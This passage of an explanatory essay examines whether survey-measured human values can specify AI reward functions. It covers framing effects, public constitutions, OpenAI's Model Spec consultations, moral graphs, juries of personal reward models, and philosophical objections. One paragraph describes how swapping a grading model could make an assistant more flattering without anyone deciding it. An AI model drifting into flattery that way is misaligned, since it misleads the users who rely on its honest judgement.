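Other effects come from the form of the question. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) describes two kidney patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. Letting participants say that they were undecided changed the preferences they expressed. Hardly anyone would argue that the value of a patient's life depends on which answers a survey offers, so a designer should try to remove such effects.

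### Telling the two kinds apart

The clause about the engineers is harder to classify. Two designers might use Chen and Xie's results to set the penalty for killing by intervention. One reasons that the clause adds no fact about the case, because every robot has programmers and the train, the miners and the robot's action are the same. She therefore treats the 10-point drop as an effect of wording and looks for a way to cancel it out.

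Her colleague thinks the clause reminds people that someone decided in advance, without any pressure, that the robot would kill in these circumstances, and that this decision will apply in every mine where the company sells the robot. On this view, the lower figure is better because the people who read about the plain robot answered without considering a relevant fact. He wants the reward function to include a feature for acts that carry out a standing policy.

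Both designers accept every number in the study. They disagree about whether it matters morally that someone planned the killing in advance, and the survey had no question about that. A larger sample would measure the drop more precisely but wouldn't show which designer is right. Averaging wouldn't be neutral either, because the designers would first have to decide which versions count as the same question. The mean for the two robot versions is 73.5%, but it falls to 70.8% if they include the engineers' version.

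### Asking people about the differences

Defenders of measured values can reply that designers needn't make this judgement alone. Researchers can test several framings, show people where their answers diverge, and ask which differences they endorse on reflection. In the mine case, each person would judge both the plain robot and the programmed one, learn that mentioning the engineers lowers support, and say whether it should. Designers would have a reason to discount the mention of the engineers if most people called it irrelevant, or to add the feature if most said that a standing policy needs stricter limits. Chen and Xie's participants each saw only one version, so they couldn't compare the two.

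It is uncertain how much reflection would change people's answers. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaco and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with more than 1,800 people. Participants primed to reflect carefully made the same judgements about philosophical cases as other participants. So asking people to think harder is probably not enough to remove the effects of framing. But showing someone two of their own answers that conflict is a different and perhaps stronger prompt.

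*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more generally that any encoding of values will misfit the new contexts that advanced AI creates, and that appealing to meta-preferences, meaning people's preferences about their own preferences, only moves the problem. This is partly right, because the wording of the follow-up question can affect the answer too. "Should it matter that engineers programmed the robot?" might get a different answer from "Should engineers follow stricter rules than someone in an emergency?" But researchers can also vary the follow-up question, and if people's answers stay the same across several versions, a designer has some reason to rely on them. New contexts are a harder problem because researchers can't test the framing of situations that nobody has thought of.

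Even an answer that didn't change with the framing would show only which differences most people accept. Suppose most people said, after reflection, that a doctor's forecast should count for more than an equally accurate one from a machine. The designer would still have to decide whether that is an acceptable reason for a patient to lose a kidney.

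## Language models: training on publicly gathered values

The mine train experiment concerned one switch on one track, but a language model answers questions about subjects as varied as abortion, homework and business plans, and no survey could cover every request it will receive. Developers can't write a penalty for each case either, as the drone programmers tried to do. Instead, they train the model on examples of human judgement or on written principles, and rely on it to generalise from these to new requests. Since 2023, several projects have tried to gather those judgements or principles from the public.

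### Where values enter training

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, then a second stage of training shapes how it behaves. In RLHF, the values at this stage come from raters' choices between answers, but the raters follow instructions. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the usual raters as a small set of paid contractors, instructed by an even smaller set of employees. If the instructions say that a good answer never takes sides on abortion, a rater who disagrees will still mark down an answer that takes a side. The dataset records only which answer the rater chose, so an outsider can't easily tell the rater's values from the employer's.

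Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, puts more of the values into a written list of principles called a constitution. The model writes two answers to the same prompt. A language model then compares them using an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" and picks one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices, as in RLHF. The reward is still a number, but it depends on how often the grading model picks one sort of answer over another instead of being set by a person.

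Each comparison uses a principle drawn from the constitution's list, so an idea that several principles repeat will influence more comparisons than an idea that appears once. Repetition therefore gives some ideas more weight than others, even though the constitution states no numerical weights.

### From statements to principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe how they used the replies to produce what they believe was the first large language model trained on principles from a public process.

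Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not allow matching by race. They also excluded anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But a large minority had not, and they may have had no say in rules for a technology that would soon affect them.

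Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant remarks, which left 275 statements. They counted some demands, such as "The AI should report illegal activity," as irrelevant because a list of principles could not meet them. That limit is sensible for a training exercise, but it removed a participant's view about how AI should behave from the record of what the public wanted.

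To choose among the 275, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. A program sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The score for a statement s multiplies the two groups' probabilities of agreeing with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A contains 80% of the participants and group B the rest. If 90% of group A and 85% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.765, and 89% of all participants support it. If 95% of group A but only 70% of group B agree with another statement, its overall support is slightly higher, at 90%, but it scores only 0.665. The rule protects a minority much more than the averaged weights of the Moral Machine voting system do. However, the minority can't use it to add anything that the majority dislikes, so the constitution is likely to omit issues on which the groups disagree and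 leave them to the model.

The researchers took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length. They had no independent reason to choose any particular cut-off score. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, above the median of 0.70, so more than half of the statements were excluded.

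Next, they merged similar statements so that an idea would not get extra weight just because several people had written it. Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless", so the two documents differed in how they weighted ideas as well as which ideas they contained.

Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction to the grading model, although the participants had voted only on the original wording. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but the meaning still shifts. Two polite answers can both satisfy the original statement, but a model following the instruction would choose the more respectful one even if the other is more useful.

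Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. Their index runs from 0, when everyone is on one side, to 1, when people are evenly split. The median was 0.25, which is a split of about 88 to 12 if nobody passes. Klingefjord and colleagues question what people were agreeing on, since the resulting statements included "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people with opposite views on abortion can both vote for that statement, and each will expect the model to agree with them.

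### What the public principles changed

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It encouraged good behaviour more often than it discouraged bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained a Public model and a Standard model that differed only in their constitutions. Both learned to be helpful from the same human feedback, so the public's principles applied only to the part of training meant to prevent harm. Both were also trained on the same harmful prompts. As a result, the grading model applied principles about clear or accessible language mainly to answers to harmful requests, where those principles may have had little effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that prompts chosen to suit the public constitution might have worked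 better.

The models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for Public, 72.4% for Standard) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models were 22 points apart on a chess-style rating for harm, but the paper's table and text label this rating in opposite ways, so it is unclear which model did better. A gap of that size means one model would win only about 53% of direct comparisons.

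Both models shared their design with Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic model of that period, so their scores are of historical interest. Their differences in behaviour are more informative. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the scientific consensus and the Standard model refused to answer, which fits the public's emphasis on objectivity. On questions of political opinion, the Public model seems to have declined to answer more often, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every American political group.

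The model trained on the views of a representative sample of Americans thus reflected Americans' opinions less closely. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and a model can't both decline to give opinions and reproduce the public's, so this result isn't a failure. The same difference between human and machine standards appeared in the mine train experiment. Asking people what they think about immigration will produce different training data from asking them what a chatbot should say about it.

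The experiment doesn't show that public participation caused the lower bias. Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles, and the model would presumably have behaved the same way. Who chose the principles still matters for their legitimacy, even if it doesn't change benchmark scores. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. Their Public model was a research exercise, and Anthropic's Claude models at the time used the Standard constitution. Later projects also consulted the public but asked people for something more specific than rules.

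### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey that compared the Spec with the judgements of about 1,000 people. Participants, who did not read the Spec, each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer may be a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. Three of the answers covered a range of realistic views, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

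To compare the rankings with the Spec, the researchers had another language model use the Spec to rank the same answers. The participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

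The 80% figure is hard to interpret. Four answers make six pairs, so if the figure counts pairs, a typical participant and the ranker disagreed on the order of about one pair in six, compared with an average of three for random rankings. That would be substantial agreement, but some of it may not come from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. A ranker that predicted people's preferences without using the Spec might also have scored well. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much the text contributed.

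The researchers used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that people would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the explanations of a million people. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals captured what they had meant.

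OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an article on an AI-news site, reports that the company updated its guidance on political content. It lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt, one to allow tailored political content and one to allow erotica for adults.

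OpenAI explains that the survey recorded individual preferences about single prompts. Someone who sees one persuasive political message may find it harmless, while a company has to consider what happens if a campaign generates millions of them. Participants also judged erotica without being asked to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. These are good reasons for caution, but OpenAI designed the survey and could have asked whether people still wanted the change in light of them. A developer that leaves a consideration out of a survey can later cite it as a reason to set aside the results.

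In October 2025, about seven weeks after the survey appeared, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adult users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, reports that the company's chief executive defended the decision against critics. The decision moved the policy towards the survey's proposal, though the company may well have made it without the survey.

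### How much the public decides

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains who writes the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of changes. The others are problems that staff find during development, changes in company policy, and new products or capabilities.

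OpenAI says that many changes to the Spec since its first version in 2024 came from public feedback, including forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input, but it gives no figure for how much of the current text this accounts for. The consultations have also been small for a product used worldwide. When it released a new version in February 2025, OpenAI described its earlier consultations as pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The 2026 Spec is a company document that public comments have helped to amend, and no outsider votes on it. At 412 Food Rescue, by contrast, the volunteers and recipient organisations had models that voted on every donation.

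The Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor developers who build on the model can override, and defaults, such as tone or format, which they can. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was less likely to adopt changes higher in this hierarchy. The public therefore has more influence over settings that users can often change themselves than over rules they cannot. Limiting public influence may be sensible for rules against helping someone build a bomb, where a mistake by the public could kill people. It is harder to defend for contested limits on speech, where the survey found some of the largest disagreements.

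### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues think surveys of rules and preferences both miss what people care about. With support from an OpenAI programme on democratic input, they developed moral graph elicitation, which asks people what they pay attention to when making a choice that matters to them. In a trial, each person in a representative sample of 500 Americans chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion. In the second, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who won't do his homework, and in the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January carried.

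A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant. If someone replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot might ask about a time when they had acted on the concern behind it, and what they had looked for. About 97% of participants ended up with a "values card", a short list of things to consider. One card might direct a model towards ways to help the girl make her own choice, and another towards older people in her life who could help her see the decision in perspective. Like the dialogue in the orchard study, the interview makes a vague value more definite, but there is a risk that the interviewer supplies some of the content.

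The second step combines the cards. Participants read short stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and say whether the person has become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" to mean that the new value clarifies what was important in the old one or balances it with something else that matters. If a majority says yes, the program draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows.

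The program then ranks the values with PageRank, a method originally designed for web pages. Suppose participants are considering how to advise someone in distress. They say that setting out several viewpoints is wiser than listing facts, and that helping the person express their own view is wiser than setting out several viewpoints. The last two values have each won one comparison, so a count of direct wins would be a tie. PageRank also passes on a share of each value's own score, usually 85%:

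Listing facts: 1

Setting out viewpoints: 1 + 0.85(1) = 1.85

Helping the person express a view: 1 + 0.85(1.85) = 2.57

The third value wins, although nobody compared it with the first. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that this will give expertise more influence without anyone having to appoint experts. In their one example, from the abortion question, the value that women with relevant experience expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. One value on one question is weak evidence. The method also assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from one comparison to the next.

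About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position on the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises and found that their own method scored higher on every question about legitimacy. But GPT-4 wrote the stories, and it had instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who agrees that a change is wiser may be responding to a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise this problem, and could test for it by giving some people a story in which the character moves in the opposite direction, to see whether they call that wiser too.

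Participants approved values from a different question about as often (38.3%) as values from the question they had chosen (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply to new situations. But they also argue that values depend heavily on context, in which case participants should have rejected more of the values from other questions. The result may be due to the program selecting values on similar themes for each person, or to participants paying little attention to context.

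A moral graph identifies which value should guide the answer in each situation, without specifying how much of one value is worth a given loss of another. To train a model, Klingefjord and colleagues propose looking up the top value for the situation and having people or another model rate how well each answer follows it. They left this to future work, so there was no trained model to compare with the two from the constitution experiment.

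### Six weights for each juror

Rachel Freedman, who led the kidney exchange survey, returned to explicit numbers in her May 2026 proposal, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. She worries that a model trained on today's values will hold society to them. She argues that if the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 had built AI and given it their values, we would now find it repressive. Repeating the whole training process whenever values change would be expensive, so she separates the expensive part from a part that is cheap to update.

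Each person gets a short list of weights. Her demonstration uses six, one for each moral foundation in a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each possible answer has a score between −2 and 2 on each foundation. The person's model calculates an answer's reward as a weighted sum of these scores, like the score for donor lungs, except that the weights can be negative.

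Suppose someone asks who should decide whom a young woman marries. One answer is that she should, which scores 1 on care, 2 on equality and −1 on authority. The other is that her parents should, which scores −1 on equality and 2 on authority. All other scores are zero. These scores are invented, but the weights are the averages that Freedman gives to three of her groups of imaginary people.

| Group | Care | Equality | Authority | She decides | Parents decide |
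|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th-century traditionalists | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| 21st-century progressives | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 21st-century conservatives | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

For the progressives, the first answer scores 1(1.2) + 2(1.2) − 1(−0.4) = 4.0. Because of the invented scores, the average conservative in the table wants parents to choose their daughter's husband, which few modern conservatives would want. If the second answer also scored −2 on care, because forcing her to marry is cruel, its total for the conservatives would fall to −0.2 and they would prefer the first. The weights can't predict a judgement until somebody decides how much care or authority an answer shows.

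When a user asks a question, the language model writes several answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule selects the winner. Rankings keep people with larger weights from gaining extra influence, as in the food charity's system. To keep up with changing values, developers would periodically ask new people a few questions, fit weights to their answers, and replace the oldest models in the jury with the new ones.

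Freedman proves a limit on how far such a jury can fall behind. The error is at most the sum of three parts: mistakes in estimating jurors' weights, the chance that a limited jury is unrepresentative, and staleness. If the population's values move by at most δ between rounds of recruitment and the jury covers the last ω rounds, staleness is at most

(ω − 1)δ / 2

With five rounds and a δ of 0.02, the staleness is 0.04. Including more rounds makes the jury larger and usually more representative but increases the staleness, so the best number of rounds depends on how fast values are changing, which developers would have to estimate.

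The demonstration used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. After 20 comparisons from each person, the fitted models correctly ordered 86% to 91% of new pairs of answers. This is encouraging for the statistical method, but the simulated people added up six weighted features, which many participants in the kidney interviews did not do. Freedman chose the weights for each century to match broad expectations about history. The six foundations also stay fixed while their weights change, so if people came to care much more about privacy, for example, a jury limited to these foundations could express that concern only indirectly.

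### What the sample decides

Freedman's simulation also shows how much the choice of people can matter. On a question about gender equality, the 16th-, 20th- and 21st-century juries chose three different answers. When a jury came from a single century, the four voting rules she tried picked the same winner in seven of nine cases. When she drew a jury evenly from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one question in three. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter most when the people are most diverse, as they are for a company with users all over the world.

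Real samples have been far less diverse. The public constitution and the moral graph used only American participants, and neither team claimed its results would hold elsewhere. Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how their method would work in countries such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates.

OpenAI's survey included people living in 19 countries, but about a third of them lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, and all of them had to be able to read English. If, for example, 80% of the Americans in the sample and 50% of everyone else favoured a permissive answer to some prompt, the sample would show 60% support. Weighting the same answers by world population would give about 51%.

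The sample is also too small to compare countries. The 18 other countries had an average of about 37 participants each, and with 37 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Each participant saw at most 20 prompts, so many prompts probably had only a few judges in any one country. The average agreement of 80% can't show whether everyone disagreed with the Spec a little or people in some places disagreed with it a lot. OpenAI recognises that disagreement among participants can reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone. It leaves the subject to future research but has released the data publicly, so others can study it.

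### Text for a model to interpret

A written principle such as "avoid disturbing animals without good reason" would cover the nesting birds missing from the farm robot's reward function, because a language model knows that birds are animals. It also allows for reasons that nobody listed. This flexibility is the main advantage of text over a table of penalties, and it is why developers rely on text for systems that handle all kinds of requests. People can also read a principle and object to it, whereas few members of the public could say whether a weight of 0.7 on authority is too high.

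The principle doesn't specify how long a detour the robot should make, however, and writing values as text hides that choice without removing it. Suppose a user asks whether a bad poem is good, and the model can give an honest answer or a kind one. A constitution has ten principles about honesty and five about kindness, and the program draws one at random for each comparison. If the grading model always follows the principle it gets, the honest answer wins two comparisons in three, and a Bradley–Terry reward model will score it about 0.69 higher. With five principles on each side, the two answers would score the same, so editing the list changes how much honesty counts against kindness, even though nobody decided what that balance should be.

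Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their constitution left conflicts between principles to the model, and say that these choices will need much more human input. OpenAI's Spec goes further by ranking its instructions to establish which the model should follow when two conflict. It also lists considerations for some difficult cases, such as preferring reversible actions. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need this guidance, because intelligence alone can't determine which ethical trade-offs to make. This is a good argument for writing the trade-offs down, but it also makes the choice of who writes them more important.

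Another weakness of text is that two language models can interpret the same sentence differently, whereas a penalty of 5 has the same value in every program that adds it up. OpenAI found that the results of its automated method could change depending on which model interpreted the text. Suppose the public approves a principle that an assistant should be respectful, and a developer later replaces the grading model with a newer one that classifies any criticism of the user as disrespectful. The assistant will become more flattering without any change to the principle's wording or another public vote.

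Concrete examples can reduce this problem. The Model Spec includes short prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. When a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, for example, the good answer helps and the bad one insists on an ethical justification first. OpenAI also publishes tests that check whether its models interpret the Spec as the company intended. To check a publicly written principle in the same way, developers would need examples that the participants had judged themselves, and would have to test each new model against those judgements before using it to grade anything.

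## Comparing the cases: can measured values fill a reward function?

In the table, "study" means that the missing content came from evidence about people's values. "Designers" and "officials" mean that it came from the people in charge, and "empty" means that nobody supplied it. Several entries simplify mixed cases.

| Case | Coverage | Meaning | Weight | Standing | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
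| Drones | Designers | Specialist models | Designers | Designers | Empty |
| Orchard | Study | Study | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Kidneys | Study | Designers | Study, as a ranking | Designers | Empty |
| Self-driving cars | Designers | Designers | Study | Designers | Empty |
| Food and lungs | Study and officials | Officials | Study and officials | Study and officials | Officials, for lungs |
| Mine train | Designers | Empty | Study, but it varies with wording | Empty | Empty |
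| Language models | Study | Left to a model | Designers | Designers | Developers, in part |

Empirical studies helped most with coverage and weight. They never settled by themselves whose values should count (standing), because whoever runs a survey has to choose the respondents before anyone answers. The food charity's participants came closest to settling it when they proposed how much each group's vote should count, but the researchers had already decided whom to invite.

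None of the studies measured both what people mean by a value and how much weight they give it. The orchard researchers let people define respect for themselves and got definitions too different to compare. The kidney and car researchers got comparable weights by fixing the meaning of each feature in advance. For example, a frequent drinker was someone who had five drinks a day, and participants could not ask why the person drank that much. A designer who needs both meanings and weights probably has to run two studies, one to find out what people mean and another to measure how much weight they give the meanings they settle on.

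The cases also needed different amounts of information. A ranking is enough to break ties between kidney patients, but the lung score requires knowing how much each attribute matters relative to every other. Officials changed many of the figures the public gave for lungs. Published reasons for the final choice exist mainly in cases where someone intended to use the rule, such as lungs and commercial language models.

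All of this assumes that a measured value is the right kind of thing to put into a reward function. Critics have challenged that assumption with four objections that no single case can settle.

### What people value and what is right

In 2017, Sotala urged psychologists to work on AI safety. A reader objected in the comments that philosophers should decide which values a machine should have, because what people believe tells us little about what is good. The reader argued that a safe machine should do what is right even if a corrupt government or a racist electorate wants something else.

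Sotala replied that no ethical theory is generally accepted, so nobody has a set of principles ready to program, and he doubted that anyone could write one down in a usable form. Philosophers have failed to define even ordinary concepts such as "man" with explicit rules, yet people apply them easily, and neural networks learn to recognise objects from examples. A machine might learn moral concepts in a similar way, and psychological research could help identify the sort of model it needs. He added that ethics advances when people come to accept arguments that have withstood criticism, so some reliance on consensus is unavoidable.

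The critic answered that physics advances in the same way, but nobody would do physics by studying the psychology of physicists. This is a strong reply. Sotala said that he meant a consensus among people who had examined a question in detail, which is quite different from a survey of the general public. A second reader, who didn't believe in moral truth, asked why anyone should care about the consensus. Sotala answered that if everyone insists on a machine with their own values, each of them will probably lose to somebody else, so a compromise is the better choice whether or not it is morally correct.

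The first critic had cited *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), in which the philosopher Selim Berker responds to the psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene had scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene found more activity in areas linked to emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. He argued that people are reluctant to push the man because of physical closeness, which has no moral importance, and that we should therefore trust their reluctance less. Berker points out that the scans don't help with the decisive step, the claim that closeness is morally irrelevant. That claim comes from moral reflection and would be just as strong or weak without the scans. Data couldn't settle the disagreement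 between the two designers about the programmed robot in the mine either, since they accepted all the same data.

Dale and Saad (2024) examine a more radical doubt in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection works like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

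If a debunking argument applies to all moral values, designers have none left to use. They can't even tell a machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because that instruction also rests on a value judgement. Dale and Saad regard these global versions as arguably the least plausible, and they do not claim that any debunking argument succeeds. Local versions, which apply to particular values such as retribution or the preference for our own species, matter more for surveys. If a local argument works, designers might remove a value from the results, or leave out respondents whose answers depend on hostility to outsiders. They might also have to count interests they had excluded, such as those of animals.

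Defenders of measured values can accept this and screen people's answers for bias, which is reasonable but doesn't produce a new number. Suppose a survey puts the penalty for disturbing the herd at 5 minutes of delay, and a designer concludes that an evolved bias makes people undervalue cattle. She still doesn't know whether the penalty should be 6 minutes or 60, just as learning about the pill wouldn't tell you where baobabs grow. She also needs a moral view to decide which influences count as biases, because evolution presumably shaped parents' love for their children too. Dale and Saad worry that an AI system trained to reject favouritism towards our own species might also dismiss the importance of friends and family.

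They therefore want AI systems to change their values too little rather than too much in response to such arguments. They reason that a correct change won't make a dangerous system safe, but a mistaken one could make a safe system dangerous. As a safeguard, they suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which acts only if most or all of its members agree. They recognise that this works poorly in situations such as motorway driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as acting.

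A survey of people's attitudes can help specify a reward function if there is already an argument for giving those attitudes a role, but it can't show that a machine ought to follow its results. For example, if the food charity owes its partner organisations a say in who gets donations, then it has to find out what they want, and asking them is a good way to do so. The claim that the charity owes them a say needs a separate argument.

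### The same choices from opposite values

Designers who distrust questionnaires and infer values from behaviour instead need to know something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot identify a person's reward function. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns rewards into actions, including any errors and biases. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

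Suppose a farm worker meets the herd every morning and can either go round it or drive through it. She always goes round, and at least three explanations fit that choice.

| Reward for going round | Reward for driving through | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes the action with the higher reward |
| −1 | 0 | She takes the action with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | She goes round whatever the rewards are |

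In the first row, she wants to spare the cattle. In the second, she would rather scatter them but mistakenly does the opposite every morning, and in the third, she doesn't care and acts from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer wouldn't show which is right. But a robot that took over her route and tried to give her what she wants would go round the herd under the first explanation and drive through it under the second.

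Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second row if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Most people would dismiss the second row as contrived, but it only puts a minus sign in front of the rewards and another in front of the planner, which adds very little to the program.

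They also argue, though they can't prove it, that realistic explanations of human behaviour are longer than the degenerate ones, because human errors are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of a person would have to include many such details, while the explanation in the third row needs only a list of what the person does.

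A robot can't avoid the problem by being cautious. If the reward for each action can be anything from −1 to 1, the worst possible loss on one morning is 2 points. A robot that tosses a coin can expect to lose at most 1 point, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own remedy is to add assumptions about how people err. They call these normative assumptions, because observation cannot supply them. We make such assumptions whenever we judge that a friend has chosen badly, and different people's judgements often agree, so they evidently share some of them. Researchers who learn rewards from human choices usually assume that people pick the better option more often than the worse one, with probability

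P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here β (beta) measures how reliably a person chooses the option with the higher score. The Bradley–Terry formula is the case where β is 1. If the farm worker goes round the herd on 90% of mornings, β times the gap between the scores must be about 2.2. The gap is therefore 2.2 if β is 1, 1.1 if β is 2, and −2.2 if β is −1. A β of −1 describes someone who tends to pick the option she likes less, and assuming that β is positive rules this out.

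The size of β matters when people answer some questions more reliably than others. If β is the same for every question, changing it multiplies every reward by the same amount, which does not affect the robot's choices. The farm survey put the penalty for disturbing the herd at 5 minutes by assuming that people answer as consistently about cattle as about delay. If β is half as large for the cattle question, the same answers mean that people prefer the longer route by the equivalent of 4 minutes instead of 2. That route takes 3 extra minutes, so the penalty becomes 7 minutes. A robot facing a 6-minute detour would drive through the herd if the penalty were 5 minutes and go around it if the penalty were 7.

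A better survey can remove this problem. Researchers could vary the length of the detour until respondents split evenly between the two routes. At that point the detour and the disturbance are equally bad, whatever the value of β. The method still assumes that people dislike delay and that their errors don't favour one route.

Accounting for systematic errors requires further assumptions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest treating human errors as the result of using limited time and memory sensibly. An AI system would then give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. This is plausible in general, but participants in the kidney studies took longer over the answers they did not usually give, so applying the rule mechanically could favour someone's exceptions over their normal view.

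Surveys are not fully exempt from the theorem, because answering a question is also behaviour. In principle, a respondent could want the opposite of everything they say. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that people mostly mean what they say, but that is also an assumption about error. Researchers could ask people which of their own choices were mistakes, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that such judgements vary between cultures and with the order of questions.

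Their result therefore rules out reading values from behaviour with no assumptions about the person. It doesn't rule out surveys or inverse reinforcement learning, but designers who use either should state their assumptions about error and show how much the final numbers depend on them. If the robot would go round a herd under one plausible assumption and through it under another, somebody has to decide what it should do.

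### Options that no single scale can order

Even perfectly rational people may have values that don't fit on one scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a well-known argument for this in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better than the other. You then try a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea and like it better than the first. If the coffee and the first tea were equally good, the second tea would have to be better than the coffee. But you may reasonably judge that neither the coffee nor the second tea tastes better than the other, so the coffee and the first tea can't have been equally good.

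No single set of scores can represent these judgements. If neither the coffee nor the first tea scores higher, both must get the same number, say 5. The improved tea then gets more than 5 and scores higher than the coffee, however small the improvement. Chang thinks the drinks are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, rather than incomparable, but a utility function can't represent either relation.

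Some philosophers reply that one drink must be better and you can't tell which. That is hard to believe about your own taste in drinks, though it is more plausible for complicated choices with uncertain results. Others say that "better" is vague, like "bald", and has no sharp boundary. This may be right, but it doesn't give designers an exact number either.

The problem is more serious in ethics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. A slightly higher salary would make moving more attractive without necessarily settling the choice. They also cite experiments indicating that some people's preferences are incomplete.

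Surveys could test whether people's choices fit a single scale, but the usual questions don't. When people split evenly between two kidney patients, the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same score. Researchers could then add a year to one patient's life expectancy and ask people to compare the improved patient with the original version and with the other patient. If 95% choose the improved patient over the original, then on a single scale, 95% should also choose the improved patient over the other one. If only 55% do, either the scale is wrong or people compare patients more reliably when they differ in just one way. Researchers would have to separate those explanations, for example by varying the number of differences between patients.

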